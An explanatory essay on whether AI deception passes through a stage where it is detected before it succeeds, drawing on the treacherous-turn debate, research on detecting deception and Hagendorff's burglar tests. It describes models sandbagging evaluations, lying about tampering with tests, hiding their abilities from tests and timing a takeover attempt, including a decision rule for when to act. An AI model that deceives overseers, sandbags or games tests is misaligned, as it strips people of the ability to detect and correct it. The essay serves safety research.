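# Is there a stage at which AI deception can be detected but does not yet succeed?

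## What the question is, and the terms it needs

AI deception is behaviour by an artificial-intelligence system that serves some goal by leading a person, or another AI system, to believe something false. Researchers have recorded it in programs built to play poker and strategy games, and in large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People disagree about how it will develop. Some expect AI systems to try deception before they are any good at it, so that developers would catch clumsy attempts over several releases before a model could fool them. Others expect the first serious attempt to come from a system that can already succeed, because a system that understands why deception would serve its goals should also understand that a failed attempt would not.

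If AI deception fails before it succeeds, engineers can treat the failures like any other fault by collecting them, tracing them to something in the training and testing whether a fix holds in the next model. If there are no such failures, the first deception that matters may go undetected, and developers will have taken false comfort from the clean record before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known version of this second possibility, the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. The opposite scenario, in which an AI reveals bad values before it can hide them, is called the "sordid stumble".

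### Deception and lying

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than the truth. The definition does not require intention, and one of the paper's cases shows why. Researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, rewarding it when a human watching through a camera approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball without ever touching it. The human approved, and training reinforced the behavior. The system did not need to be aware of the human to cause the false belief, and it made no statement.

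*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies language models playing the computer game of that name. It defines deception as a statement, true or false, or an action that aims to mislead and gain an advantage, and lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect. This report modifies both definitions slightly. Here, deception is a true or false statement, or an action, that serves a goal by causing someone to believe something false, and lying is knowingly asserting something false.

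Lying and deception can each occur without the other. In an example of deception without lying from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's example of lying without deception is hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce invented facts. This conflicts with their own word "intentionally", because a model with no inkling that its claim is false is not lying. A better example is a student who cheated but tells a dean that he did not. He does not expect the dean to believe him, but he knows that this dean never punishes a student who has not confessed. Some philosophers deny that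 he lies, since they think a lie requires an intention to deceive. Cases like his are marginal, and setting them aside lets us treat lying as one form of deception.

Mary's answer is the more troublesome of the two. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard tests) for deceptive output from language models. All of them test fabrication, but only 18% test omission, and just three touch on true statements that mislead, none as its main subject. Such statements pass a fact-check, so a detector's good record on lies may be little evidence of how well it would catch a model with Mary's skill.

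"Deceive" is a success verb, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains: a lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deceiving someone requires giving them a false belief. The question therefore requires counting attempts, meaning statements or actions that would serve the goal if the other party believed them. Failed attempts are hard to identify because they leave only an odd output, which may be a plain mistake. A second survey titled *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three signs that distinguish deception from mistakes without appealing to intention: the false signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver believes and does. Only the first two can appear when the attempt fails. A developer who sees one model make one false claim cannot apply even those, and may well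 dismiss the claim as a hallucination.

### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when it tries, and its propensity is how often it does so unprompted. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to scheming, the covert pursuit of goals at odds with what people want from the system. They ask separately whether an agent can scheme when instructed to and whether it does so voluntarily.

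Much of the evidence on deception comes from social deduction games, in which a hidden minority must mislead a majority that is trying to identify it. In Werewolf, disguised werewolves kill villagers one by one, and the survivors debate and vote on whom to execute. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used a text version of Among Us, in which five crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while two impostors fake tasks and kill crewmates when they can do so unseen. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win if they complete all their tasks or remove both impostors before time runs out.

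The models in that study received the rules but no advice on how to deceive, and they came up with their own alibis and diversions. But Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the game measures capability, not willingness, because it requires impostors to deceive. How well a model lies as an impostor may not predict how often it would lie to a customer.

### Detectability

Detectability is how often a stated detector identifies deception at a stated rate of false alarms. The detector may be a lay person, an expert, another model or a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The definition includes the false-alarm rate because a detector that calls everything deceptive catches every deception. Even a low rate can leave many false alarms to check. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that flags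 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones will flag 900 deceptive answers and 9,990 honest ones out of a million. Somebody must then check them all, and only about one in twelve will be deceptive.

Any such score has to be compared with the chance level, the score that guessing would give. With two equally likely answers, that is 50%. In Among Us, when all seven players are still in the game, two of the six players a crewmate can accuse are impostors, so a random accusation is right one time in three. A hit rate of 45% is therefore better than chance in that game but worse than chance on a yes-or-no question.

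Many detectors produce a score instead of a verdict. Researchers commonly measure their performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One of the probes that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried on their game reached 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying. They also tried single features that another network had extracted from a model's activations. The best of these scored 0.967, while several related to honesty scored exactly 0.5, no better than guessing. One feature for contexts that involve deception scored 0.182 because it usually ranked honest play above deceptive play. Reversing its scores would have given 0.818.

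A weakness of the AUROC is that it averages over every possible false-alarm rate. If a detector scores 5 of every 100 honest answers above all the deceptive ones and the other 95 below them, its AUROC is 0.95, but it catches no deception at any setting that keeps false alarms under 5%.

### Effectiveness

Effectiveness is how often deception produces the belief, action or payoff it aims at. Deception can produce some of these without the others. For example, an impostor in a social deduction game may convince every other player that it is innocent (the belief) and so avoid being voted out (the action), but still fail to win the game (the payoff).

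In games the payoff is easy to count, and researchers often convert wins and losses into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected win rate:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For an impostor rated 1700 facing crewmates with an average rating of 1500, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76, so the impostor should win about 76% of such games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso start every model at 1500 and, after each game, add 32 × (result − expected win rate) to its rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The impostor in the example would gain about 8 points for a win and lose about 24 for a loss. Each model has separate ratings for its games as an impostor and as a crewmate.

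An Elo rating is relative to the opposition, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. If deceivers and detectors improve at the same pace, their ratings can stay the same. A low rating as an impostor doesn't prove that the other players saw through the deception, because crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks.

### Noticed or not, successful or not

Detectability and effectiveness are separate properties of an attempt at deception. People may notice the attempt or miss it, and in either case it may succeed or fail, which gives four possible outcomes.

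The hopeful side of the dispute has in mind the cell where deception is noticed and fails. In Hoodwinked, a social deduction game set in a house with one secret killer, GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model in 2023) played a killer named Lena. A player called Sally told the group that she had seen Lena commit the murder, and Lena replied that she had been in the bathroom the whole time. Sally, at least, cannot have believed this denial, which Park and colleagues quote. The deception would fail completely if the group voted to banish Lena.

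Deception can also succeed when the victim notices it too late. CICERO, a program that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, once played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. The person playing Russia noticed the betrayal and asked for an explanation, but only after the attack. It is less clear whether that agreement was deceptive from the start than in another game, where CICERO, as France, promised to defend England in the North Sea after arranging with Germany to invade there. Late discovery doesn't help the player under attack, but a developer may still learn a good deal from it if the damage is survivable.

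In Among Us, an impostor can deceive the crewmates without anyone suspecting and still lose because they finish their tasks.

The remaining cell, unnoticed and successful, contains the case that people cite most often. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 had to hire a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Park and colleagues note that a human evaluator gave the model hints several times when it got stuck, although nobody suggested that it lie. The worker didn't notice the lie, but it was obvious to the evaluators, who could follow the whole exchange. Saying that AI deception "can be detected" is therefore incomplete without specifying the detector.

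### The window

A generation is a new release of a developer's leading model, or of the best model available. The window is the series of generations in which models attempt deception, but detectors usually catch the attempts and the attempts usually fail. It lies between two thresholds, the generation at which attempts begin and the generation at which they usually succeed.

| Generation | Noticed, per 100 attempts | Successful, per 100 attempts |
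|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 80 |

The rows do not add up to 100, because the two columns measure different things. In generation B, at least ten attempts went unnoticed but failed, and more did if some of the noticed attempts succeeded.

If "usually" means more than half the time, A and B fall inside the window and C comes after it, so the developer has had two generations to learn from. The one-half cut-off is a convention, and it isn't cautious. Thirty successes in 100 would be tolerable for bluffs at poker but alarming for attempts to disable a safety check. Anyone worried about a single disastrous success would want to consider the window closed well before B.

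Now suppose that A and B have exactly the skill shown in the table but never try to deceive, and that C is the first generation to try. The window is then empty, even though each model's skill at deception is unchanged. When the window opens depends on the models' propensity to deceive, and when it closes depends on their capability relative to the detectors that exist at the time. Games and instructed tests require the model to deceive, so they provide evidence only about when the window closes. They can show that models of a certain generation deceive badly, but not that those models would have tried to deceive without being required to.

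## Arguments for and against a detectable stage

The argument for a detectable stage depends on three premises. First, AI systems begin to attempt deception while they are still bad at it. Second, their skill grows slowly enough that developers release several generations before the systems become good at it. Third, people notice the unskilled attempts and recognize them as deception.

A detectable stage requires three conditions. First, models must attempt deception before they are skilled at it, or there will be no clumsy attempts to catch. Second, the clumsy phase must last long enough to show up in a released model. If models go from poor to excellent liars in six months and a developer releases one model a year, the phase can fall entirely between two releases. Third, developers must recognize the clumsy attempts as deception. If the attempts look like ordinary mistakes, developers will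 fix some bugs and learn nothing about deception.

### Having values and faking them

Ben Goertzel, who works on building machines with general intelligence, reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in a 2015 essay of the same title. He granted that Bostrom's fears have some logical foundation, but complained that people talk about Bostrom's worst cases as if he had shown them to be likely, when he has shown only that they are possible. In 2016 Goertzel gave a more specific reason to doubt the treacherous turn, claiming that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them.

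Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Goertzel's reason, that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". By their account, he thinks an AI less intelligent than its overseers will probably show its bad values before it has learned that people object to them, let alone how to hide them. He expects that people, who are smarter and still in control, will then reprogram it or shut it down. Goertzel had no name for this view, so Baum and colleagues called it the sordid stumble.

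A sordid stumble does not guarantee a stage at which deception is detectable but fails. An AI that doesn't know people object to its behaviour has no reason to hide it, so it will misbehave openly at first. Developers would learn that its values were bad, but they wouldn't see it try to deceive anyone. Clumsy deception can happen only after the AI learns that people object and before it learns to conceal things well. Goertzel's remark about the web of lies is a reason to expect that period to be long.

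The difficulty of keeping lies consistent is a weaker reason to expect a detectable stage than it seems, because a model can sometimes fake good values without telling many lies. A clerk who plans to rob the bank next year can simply do his job well until then. He has no false story to maintain, and he needs the same knowledge of good conduct as an honest clerk. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, whether or not they come to share them. Pretending may therefore take little extra effort for a model that only has to behave well for now, but much more for one that is already misbehaving and has to explain it away.

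A more recent argument also holds that models learn good goals before they could have any use for deception. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton expects models to understand the goal their developers intend before they have long-term goals or situational awareness (a model's knowledge that it is a model and that people are training it). Wheaton also considers long-term goals much harder to train. If a model already pursues the intended goal when it first becomes able to plan a deception, it has no motive to deceive. There would then be no stage at which deception is detectable but unsuccessful, and developers would not need one.

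### What the disagreement is worth in numbers

Baum and colleagues put the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel into a fault tree, a diagram that risk analysts use to break a disaster down into the events it requires. The disaster here is a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most domains. It requires six events, so its probability is the product of six probabilities. Baum and colleagues set three of these to 1 because Bostrom and Goertzel don't disagree about them in the arguments under study. For each of the other three, they estimated the probability implied by each man's position and then chose how much weight to give each.

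| Event | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People fail to contain the AI | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| People fail to give it safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The weighted probability for the first row is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. The other two come to 0.55 and 0.905, and the product of all three is about 0.25. Bostrom's figures alone give 0.51, Goertzel's alone give 0.10, and equal weights give 0.26.

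Only the first row concerns the treacherous turn and the sordid stumble. If we give Bostrom all the weight in that row and leave the other two rows unchanged, the risk is 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 30%. If we give Goertzel all the weight instead, it is about 25%. Most of the fivefold gap between Bostrom and Goertzel comes from their disagreements about whether an AI will end up with good values.

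That small difference is an assumption. Baum and colleagues chose a gap of ten percentage points because containment also depends on other things, such as how fast the AI improves. They had low confidence in all their figures, offered them mainly as an illustration, and warned that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The model also leaves out the possibility that Bostrom and Goertzel are both wrong.

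Their 90% weight on the sordid stumble rests partly on evidence that is now out of date. They pointed out that AI systems could already learn complex tasks such as recognising faces but were nowhere near outwitting people with lies. That was fair in 2017, but six years later GPT-4 told a worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker believed it. They also thought that an AI would behave badly long before it could deceive, leaving people plenty of time to contain it. This is still arguable, but they offered it as a judgment, without data.

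### The treacherous turn

In Bostrom's scenario, the AI never goes through a stage of trying to deceive people and failing. At first it behaves well because it can do only simple things, which aren't affected by the difference between its values and ours. As it becomes more intelligent, it realizes that its makers would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own values, and that it can avoid this by pretending to share theirs. It cooperates until it is strong enough to take control, and then pursues its own goals.

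The pretence is deception, because the AI's good conduct misleads people about its values. But it works from the first day, so there is no generation of models that tries to deceive and usually fails. The AI's conduct also improves as it becomes more intelligent, until the turn, so a developer who judges models by their conduct will become more confident as the danger grows.

Two of Bostrom's variations make it even harder to learn from failures. In one, the AI doesn't care about its own survival because it expects its makers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might even deceive the engineers by malfunctioning on purpose, so that when they catch and study the failure, they draw a reassuring but false conclusion about how AI works and trust the next system more.

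In the other variation, the AI doesn't deceive anyone until very late. Its goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for years the only way to do this is to be useful and pleasant. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong before then, because the AI was hiding nothing.

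These stories show that waiting is a coherent strategy, but not that training will produce a system that follows it, which is the kind of gap Goertzel complained about. While still weak, the AI would need to have long-term goals and understand its makers' intentions accurately. It would also have to avoid giving itself away even once in what may be millions of conversations.

### Can smooth progress end in a surprise?

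People who work on AI safety call a failure a "warning shot" if it is bad enough to alert everyone but not bad enough to be final. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that deception is unlikely to produce one. He expects the first advanced AI systems to be much alike. Training a system will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies. Most other organisations will buy access, and those that build their own will copy a proven method rather than risk an expensive failed training run. If the shared design is deceptive and nobody notices during training, the copies can coordinate and all turn on people at once.

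Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that this requires a sudden jump in ability. The world's AI systems would collectively have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated treacherous turn. Shah argued that any reasons to expect gradual progress in a single system apply equally to all of them together. He also asked why a system that deceives should be good at hiding it.

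Hubinger answered that if a deceptive AI isn't good at hiding its deception, its developers should find out during training and not deploy it. Shah would count that discovery as a warning, but Hubinger wanted to keep the term for obvious harm in the real world, because studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory doesn't give people an example like Chernobyl. He accepted, however, that similarity between AI systems hardly changes the chance of catching a deceptive one in the lab. A detectable stage requires only that somebody catches the attempts at deception, so the two men disagree about it much less than they seem to. They mainly disagree about whether anything will happen in public, where it might prompt a government to act.

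Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, then described how a takeover attempt could come without warning even if AI abilities never jump suddenly. He separated three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you are currently able to take over. If all three grow smoothly but the last two mature first, the AI will be good enough at judging its chances to wait until they are high, and its first takeover attempt will succeed. He compared this to a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has grown gradually.

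Shah replied that the same reasoning would imply that no human ever deceives another until he can take over the world. People constantly deceive each other for smaller gains, and he saw no reason why AI systems wouldn't. An AI might, for example, trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Kokotajlo thought that such a system would usually end up worse off, because the executive would try to recover the money and shut it down. He allowed exceptions, such as an AI that spends the money on copying itself to a country beyond the executive's reach, or one that wants something it can get quickly and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

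By the end Shah agreed that we may never see an AI try to take over and fail before one tries and succeeds. He didn't think this mattered much, because he expected many lesser warnings. He gave probabilities for them, assuming that progress is smooth and that AI systems capable of the harm in question are in wide use before anyone has solved the problem. He put 95% on incidents that do a little damage and mainly reduce trust, such as a cleaning robot that sweeps dust under the rug knowing that its owner would disapprove. He put 90% on incidents comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement by an AI that runs a company, and 60% on something that would be huge news, such as an AI that blows up a rival's building after hiding the plan from everyone. He put 20% on a failed attempt to take over the world.

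These are one man's guesses from the days of GPT-3, but real examples of his mildest category now exist. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, described some of them to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Programmers often check code with small automatic tests, and some models have learned to pass by tampering with the tests instead of writing code that works. When asked whether they did this, the models may reason that they did but don't want the user to know, and then deny it.

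Kokotajlo's argument is sound, but it applies best where failure is ruinous and success is permanent, as in a mutiny or a takeover. It has little force for a lie that has no consequences if it fails. There could therefore be a long detectable stage for petty deception and none for the kind people fear most. If so, it matters how much people learn from the petty kind. Kokotajlo expected small incidents to make companies and governments only moderately more careful, while Shah expected them to persuade experts, and through them politicians.

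### Models that cannot afford to wait

Waiting makes sense for a system only if it will still exist later. One case Shah put to Hubinger was a capable model with bad goals that knows a new version will soon replace it, and so tries a plan it expects to fail.

The choice comes down to a simple comparison. Let p be the chance that an attempt now would succeed, P the chance that a later attempt would, and s the chance that the model's goals survive until then, in the model itself or in a successor. If being caught costs the model nothing extra, because it is about to be replaced anyway, it does better to act now whenever

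p > s × P

A model might have a 5% chance of success if it acts now and a 90% chance if it waits and its goals survive. If its goals have a 3% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 2.7% chance of success, so it should act now. If they have a 50% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 45% chance of success, so it should keep quiet.

Developers retrain and replace their models often, which suggests a low s and therefore many desperate attempts. Hubinger answered that developers tend to build the next model by further training the last one, or with its help, and use similar methods in any case. The successor may then inherit the old model's goals, and a model that expects this has less reason to hurry. It may prefer to influence the successor, which would be a less conspicuous form of deception.

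Models can also misjudge p. Their abilities are uneven, so a system that writes excellent code may badly overestimate its ability to fool an accountant. Such a model would give itself away even if it intended to wait for the right moment. Kokotajlo's argument therefore requires models to become good early on at both deception and judging their own ability to deceive.

### One try or many

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers can practise only on AI systems too weak to overpower them. Their methods would then have to work the first time on a system that is strong enough, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake. A detectable stage would not refute this argument, since developers could catch and correct clumsy deception in five generations of AI systems and still find that their methods fail in the sixth, the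 first in which failure is fatal.

Critics of the book reply that the argument requires a large difference in capability between the last weak system and the first strong one. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the one before, a fix that worked five times has a fair chance of working again. This reply depends on how fast skill grows between releases, and Goertzel, whose argument the optimists favour most, gives them little support on that point. He agrees with Bostrom that science often advances step by step until a breakthrough upsets everything, and he expects the passage from human-level AI to a transformed world to take significantly less than 16 years. Controlled tests are a better guide than progress in general because they give some evidence on whether deceptive ability in particular arrives abruptly.

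### Deception without a first lie

The arguments so far assume that an AI starts to deceive at some point, early or late. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, helped devise a thought experiment in which there is no such point. A company accused of manipulating people promises to show them only unbiased news. It trains a system to choose stories and uses readers' judgments as the measure of whether each one is biased. Those readers have biases of their own, so the system learns to choose stories that seem unbiased to them.

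Each reader has beliefs that affect the labels they give, and those beliefs change with what they read. On day t, the system tries to minimise

Σ over readers, Σ over days t to t + τ, of b(story shown that day; reader's beliefs that day)

where b is how biased the reader finds the story and τ is how far ahead the system plans. There are two ways to reduce this sum. The system can pick stories that suit the reader's present beliefs, or it can pick stories today that change the reader's beliefs, so that tomorrow's stories seem fairer. The formula makes no distinction between them.

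The system moves from the first method to the second in four steps:

1. By trial and error it finds that some readers, with certain beliefs, are easy to satisfy.
2. It finds that certain stories shift people's beliefs strongly in a particular direction.
3. It puts these together and starts to push certain types of reader towards the beliefs that make people easy to satisfy.
4. With enough experience it generalises this to everyone, and has a strategy that adapts to whoever is reading.

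An AI system might discover early on that one blatantly biased story among twenty others makes the twenty look fair by comparison. This trick works on people with opposite politics if the system changes which story is blatantly biased. It could learn this by experimenting on many users, without understanding what bias is.

This is deception as defined here, because it serves the system's goal by giving readers a false belief about what they are reading. It also fits the premise that attempts begin while skill is low. But these attempts are hard to notice. The system never lies, so watching for its first lie would not reveal them. Its training also keeps whatever has already worked on somebody, so there are few obvious failures to see.

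Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a similar incentive for a much more capable system, an imaginary model called Alex that understands how people are training it. Human judges make systematic errors, so deceit sometimes earns Alex a higher score than honesty. Alex scores best by always seeming safe while occasionally manipulating the judges. Unlike the news system, Alex deceives knowingly, but in both cases training rewards only the deception that the judges miss.

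Both arguments assume that only the judges check the system's behavior. The news company could pay a few careful readers to rate a sample of stories and compare their ratings with the public's. It could also test whether the system manipulates simulated readers whose beliefs the company can inspect. A system as simple as the one in the example could not distinguish a test from real use, so it would manipulate the simulated readers where the company could see it. In a real case of deception that arose from training on human judgments, OpenAI's robot hand fooled its human judge by hovering in front of the ball, and the researchers found out. The newsfeed argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on the people who provide the training signal to detect manipulation, but it doesn't show that nobody else could.

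Detection also has to lead to a real repair. The paper that introduced the newsfeed example warns against repeatedly restarting and adjusting a system until it stops setting off alarms. That procedure selects for any system that doesn't set off alarms, whether it is honest or deceives without being detected.

### What a clean record means

Suppose a developer tests a new model for deception and finds none. Before the test, she thought there was a 60% chance that the model was honest, a 30% chance that it was a clumsy deceiver and a 10% chance that it was a skilled one. The test always exposes a clumsy deceiver and never exposes a skilled one. A clean result therefore rules out a clumsy deceiver and leaves an honest model six times as likely as a skilled deceiver. Her confidence that the model is honest should rise from 60% to about 86%, and the chance of deception should fall from 40% to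 about 14%. But the chance of a skilled deceiver rises from 10% to about 14%.

Adam Jermyn, who has written about detecting deceptive models, considered a more worrying pattern. Deception requires certain abilities, such as a model's understanding of its own situation or its ability to manipulate the people who rate it. In this pattern, scores on tests of these abilities rise from small models to medium-sized ones and then fall in the largest. The largest models may really be worse at these things, but larger models are rarely worse at anything, so Jermyn would suspect them of hiding what they can do.

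One of the checks he proposed is to damage the large model slightly, for example by switching off random parts of it, and repeat the measurement. Damage shouldn't make a model better at anything, so if its score for deceptive abilities goes up, it was probably hiding them and can no longer do so. Medium-sized models deserve the closest attention because they may be only just able to hide their abilities.

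Jermyn recognized that his method could fail, because a model capable enough to hide its abilities may also predict that a falling score would look suspicious and make its score level off instead. Models of middling ability may also never try to deceive. If the motive to deceive develops later than the skill, models will already be good at deception by the time they have a motive for it. Concealment doesn't always require a motive. In a variation on the newsfeed example, readers are angry to learn that a machine has been writing their news. The system discovers that stories that look machine-made get better ratings, so it writes worse than it could.

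Jermyn concluded that past a certain level of deceptive ability, we can't learn anything from tests of behaviour. Hobbhahn worries that this point is close. "We're potentially in a closing window with respect to scheming," he told Wiblin in the same 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on 19 September 2025. By "window" he meant the time left in which studying the problem still works, and he called for a large research programme to begin at once.

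The interview contains evidence that deception begins early. In one of Apollo's tests, models could discover that their developers would remove their mathematical ability if they did too well. Nobody told them to protect that ability, but they often reasoned that they wanted to keep it, chose a believable number of questions to get wrong, such as six out of ten, and got that many wrong. They wrote this reasoning where the researchers could read it, which made the deception easy to detect. Hobbhahn thinks that today's models have preferences rather than coherent goals, and that these preferences will become more fixed as developers train models on tasks that last days or weeks instead of hours.

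Hobbhahn also gave reasons to think that the clumsiness won't last. Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to scheme, which greatly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. The models were also getting better at recognising tests, and they schemed less when they thought they were in one. Their written reasoning is becoming harder to interpret too. Hobbhahn read out a passage that included the words "glean synergy customizing illusions" and asked whether a model that writes such things is scheming, and nobody could say. If researchers can't understand an attempt even when it is written out, the detectable stage is ending because detection is getting harder, even if the models are no more skilled than before.

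### Facts that would separate the two sides

The clearest test is whether models attempt deception without being asked to, even when they are likely to be caught. Someone who expects a treacherous turn should predict few such attempts from any model that understands its situation, while someone who expects a stumble should predict many. The models that lied about tampering with tests are evidence for a stumble, but only when the stakes are small. Kokotajlo could accept all of these cases and still expect the first takeover attempt to succeed.

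The two sides also make different predictions about how a model behaves when it believes it is being watched. A model that holds back from deceiving until it is likely to succeed should behave better under observation, and the gap between its watched and unwatched behaviour should widen as models become more capable. By contrast, if a model is merely bad at deception, it should be caught about as often either way.

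Kokotajlo's argument depends on whether models become good at deceiving people and at judging their own chances of success before they are able to take over. Researchers could get some idea of how well a model judges its chances by asking it to predict whether a given lie will succeed and comparing its predictions with the results. If models are overconfident, some of their attempts will fail, and researchers can learn from those failures. If models already lie and predict well while they are far too weak to take over, there is a serious possibility that they will wait until they expect to succeed.

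To test the newsfeed argument, researchers can compare the judgments of the people who supply a system's training signal with those of independent judges who have more time and information. If the independent judges regularly find deception that the training signal rewarded, then deception succeeds from the start against the people supplying that signal, and whether there is a detectable stage depends on someone paying for independent judges.

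All sides of the dispute care about how much capability increases from one generation of AI to the next and whether fixes for deception last. Yudkowsky and Soares expect fixes to fail when a much more capable system arrives. Their critics should expect a fix developed on one generation to keep working on the next, even when the model has no sign that it is being tested.

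## Whether deceptive ability appears gradually or suddenly in controlled tests

How long the clumsy stage lasts depends on how quickly models get better at deceiving. Researchers can study this by putting many models in the same situation and counting how often each makes the deceptive move. In July 2023, Hagendorff tested ten language models this way, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 (*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*).

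### The burglar tests

Hagendorff first tested whether models understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In one task, you are in a house with a visitor, and only you know that one room contains something cheap and another something extremely expensive. The visitor asks where the expensive thing is, and you point to the wrong room. The model has to say where the visitor will look. In the other task, you stick a false label on a box instead of pointing.

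The deception tasks use the same rooms and boxes, but the visitor is a burglar and you want to stop him from stealing the expensive item. The model chooses which room to point to, or which box to label. In the simple version, the deceptive choice is the wrong room. In the harder version, a friend has told you that the burglar expects a trick. He will avoid whichever room you point to, so the deceptive choice is a double bluff, in which you point to the room that really holds the item.

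GPT-4 wrote 120 variants of every task, with different names, objects and details, and Hagendorff presented each variant with the two options in both orders. Each model therefore got 240 questions per task, and guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers from the two newest models.

| Model | Simple lie, rooms | Simple lie, boxes | Double bluff, rooms | Double bluff, boxes |
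|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 89.58 | 97.92 | 5.83 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4 | 98.33 | 100.00 | 11.67 | 62.08 |

Older models did much worse at simple lies. GPT-2 XL averaged 49.58%, and text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3, averaged 62.71%. On the double bluffs, an earlier version of GPT-3 averaged 48.33% by guessing. ChatGPT scored far lower because it almost always told the simple lie to a burglar who was expecting it, so the burglar would have found the valuables more than nine times in ten. This is the sort of incompetent deception the optimists hope to see.

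ChatGPT failed even though it could predict where a visitor would look after somebody warned him about a trick, with 86% accuracy for rooms and 94% for boxes. It didn't use this knowledge when it had to choose what to tell the burglar. This model, at least, was much better at predicting beliefs than at manipulating them.

When Hagendorff added a sentence telling the models to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, GPT-4's score on double bluffs rose from 11.67% to 70% with rooms and from 62.08% to 72.92% with boxes. ChatGPT's scores barely changed. Because GPT-4 improved without any change to the model itself, part of an apparent leap between model generations may come from how well the prompt draws out an ability that was already there.

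Hagendorff also ran the simple tasks without the burglar or the goal, leaving an ordinary visitor who wants to see the expensive item. ChatGPT and GPT-4 still misdirected him 17% of the time on average. Hagendorff interpreted this as a slight misalignment, though a wrong answer that serves no goal may only be a mistake. GPT-4 misdirected the visitor less often than ChatGPT (0.42% against 9.17% with rooms, and 22.92% against 35.83% with boxes), even though it was better at deceiving when the task gave it a reason to. Hagendorff then added a passage asking the model to imagine itself among rivals and consider unethical strategies, and used tricks to get past its refusals. GPT-4's rates rose to 59.58% with rooms and 90.83% with boxes.

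### What the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 leaves open

PNAS published the study the following year as *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024). The abstract calls deception strategies "nonexistent in earlier LLMs", which is too strong, because text-davinci-003 averaged 62.71% over at least 480 answers, a score that guessing would almost never produce. The model may have responded to a surface cue instead of reasoning about the burglar, but its answers already leaned towards deception.

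The scores also don't show whether the ability rose steadily, slowly and then quickly, or all at once between a model near 60% and the next one above 90%. Only tests of intermediate versions could distinguish these possibilities. Models that appear separately on a chart were not always released far apart in time, either. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and the first ChatGPT within days of each other in November 2022, although Hagendorff tested a later version of ChatGPT.

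The cause of the improvement is also unclear. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on what these models can do, lists three candidates: larger models, memorisation from larger sets of training text, and newer training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The cause matters for the window because, if size produces the skill, a developer can look for early signs in smaller models before training a big one. The skill may instead appear partway through the training of a single model if a training method produces it.

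*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that Hagendorff found an important difference in capability between generations, but objects to drawing broader conclusions from it. The prompt describes where everything is, what the burglar knows and what the model is supposed to want, which leaves deception as the only solution. On this account, newer models should do better at such puzzles simply because they learn from more text about people who deceive to get what they want. The objection is fair, and Hagendorff made no claim about how inclined models are to deceive in general. His tests also don't measure detection, because the burglar is fictional and nobody had to believe the model or catch it.

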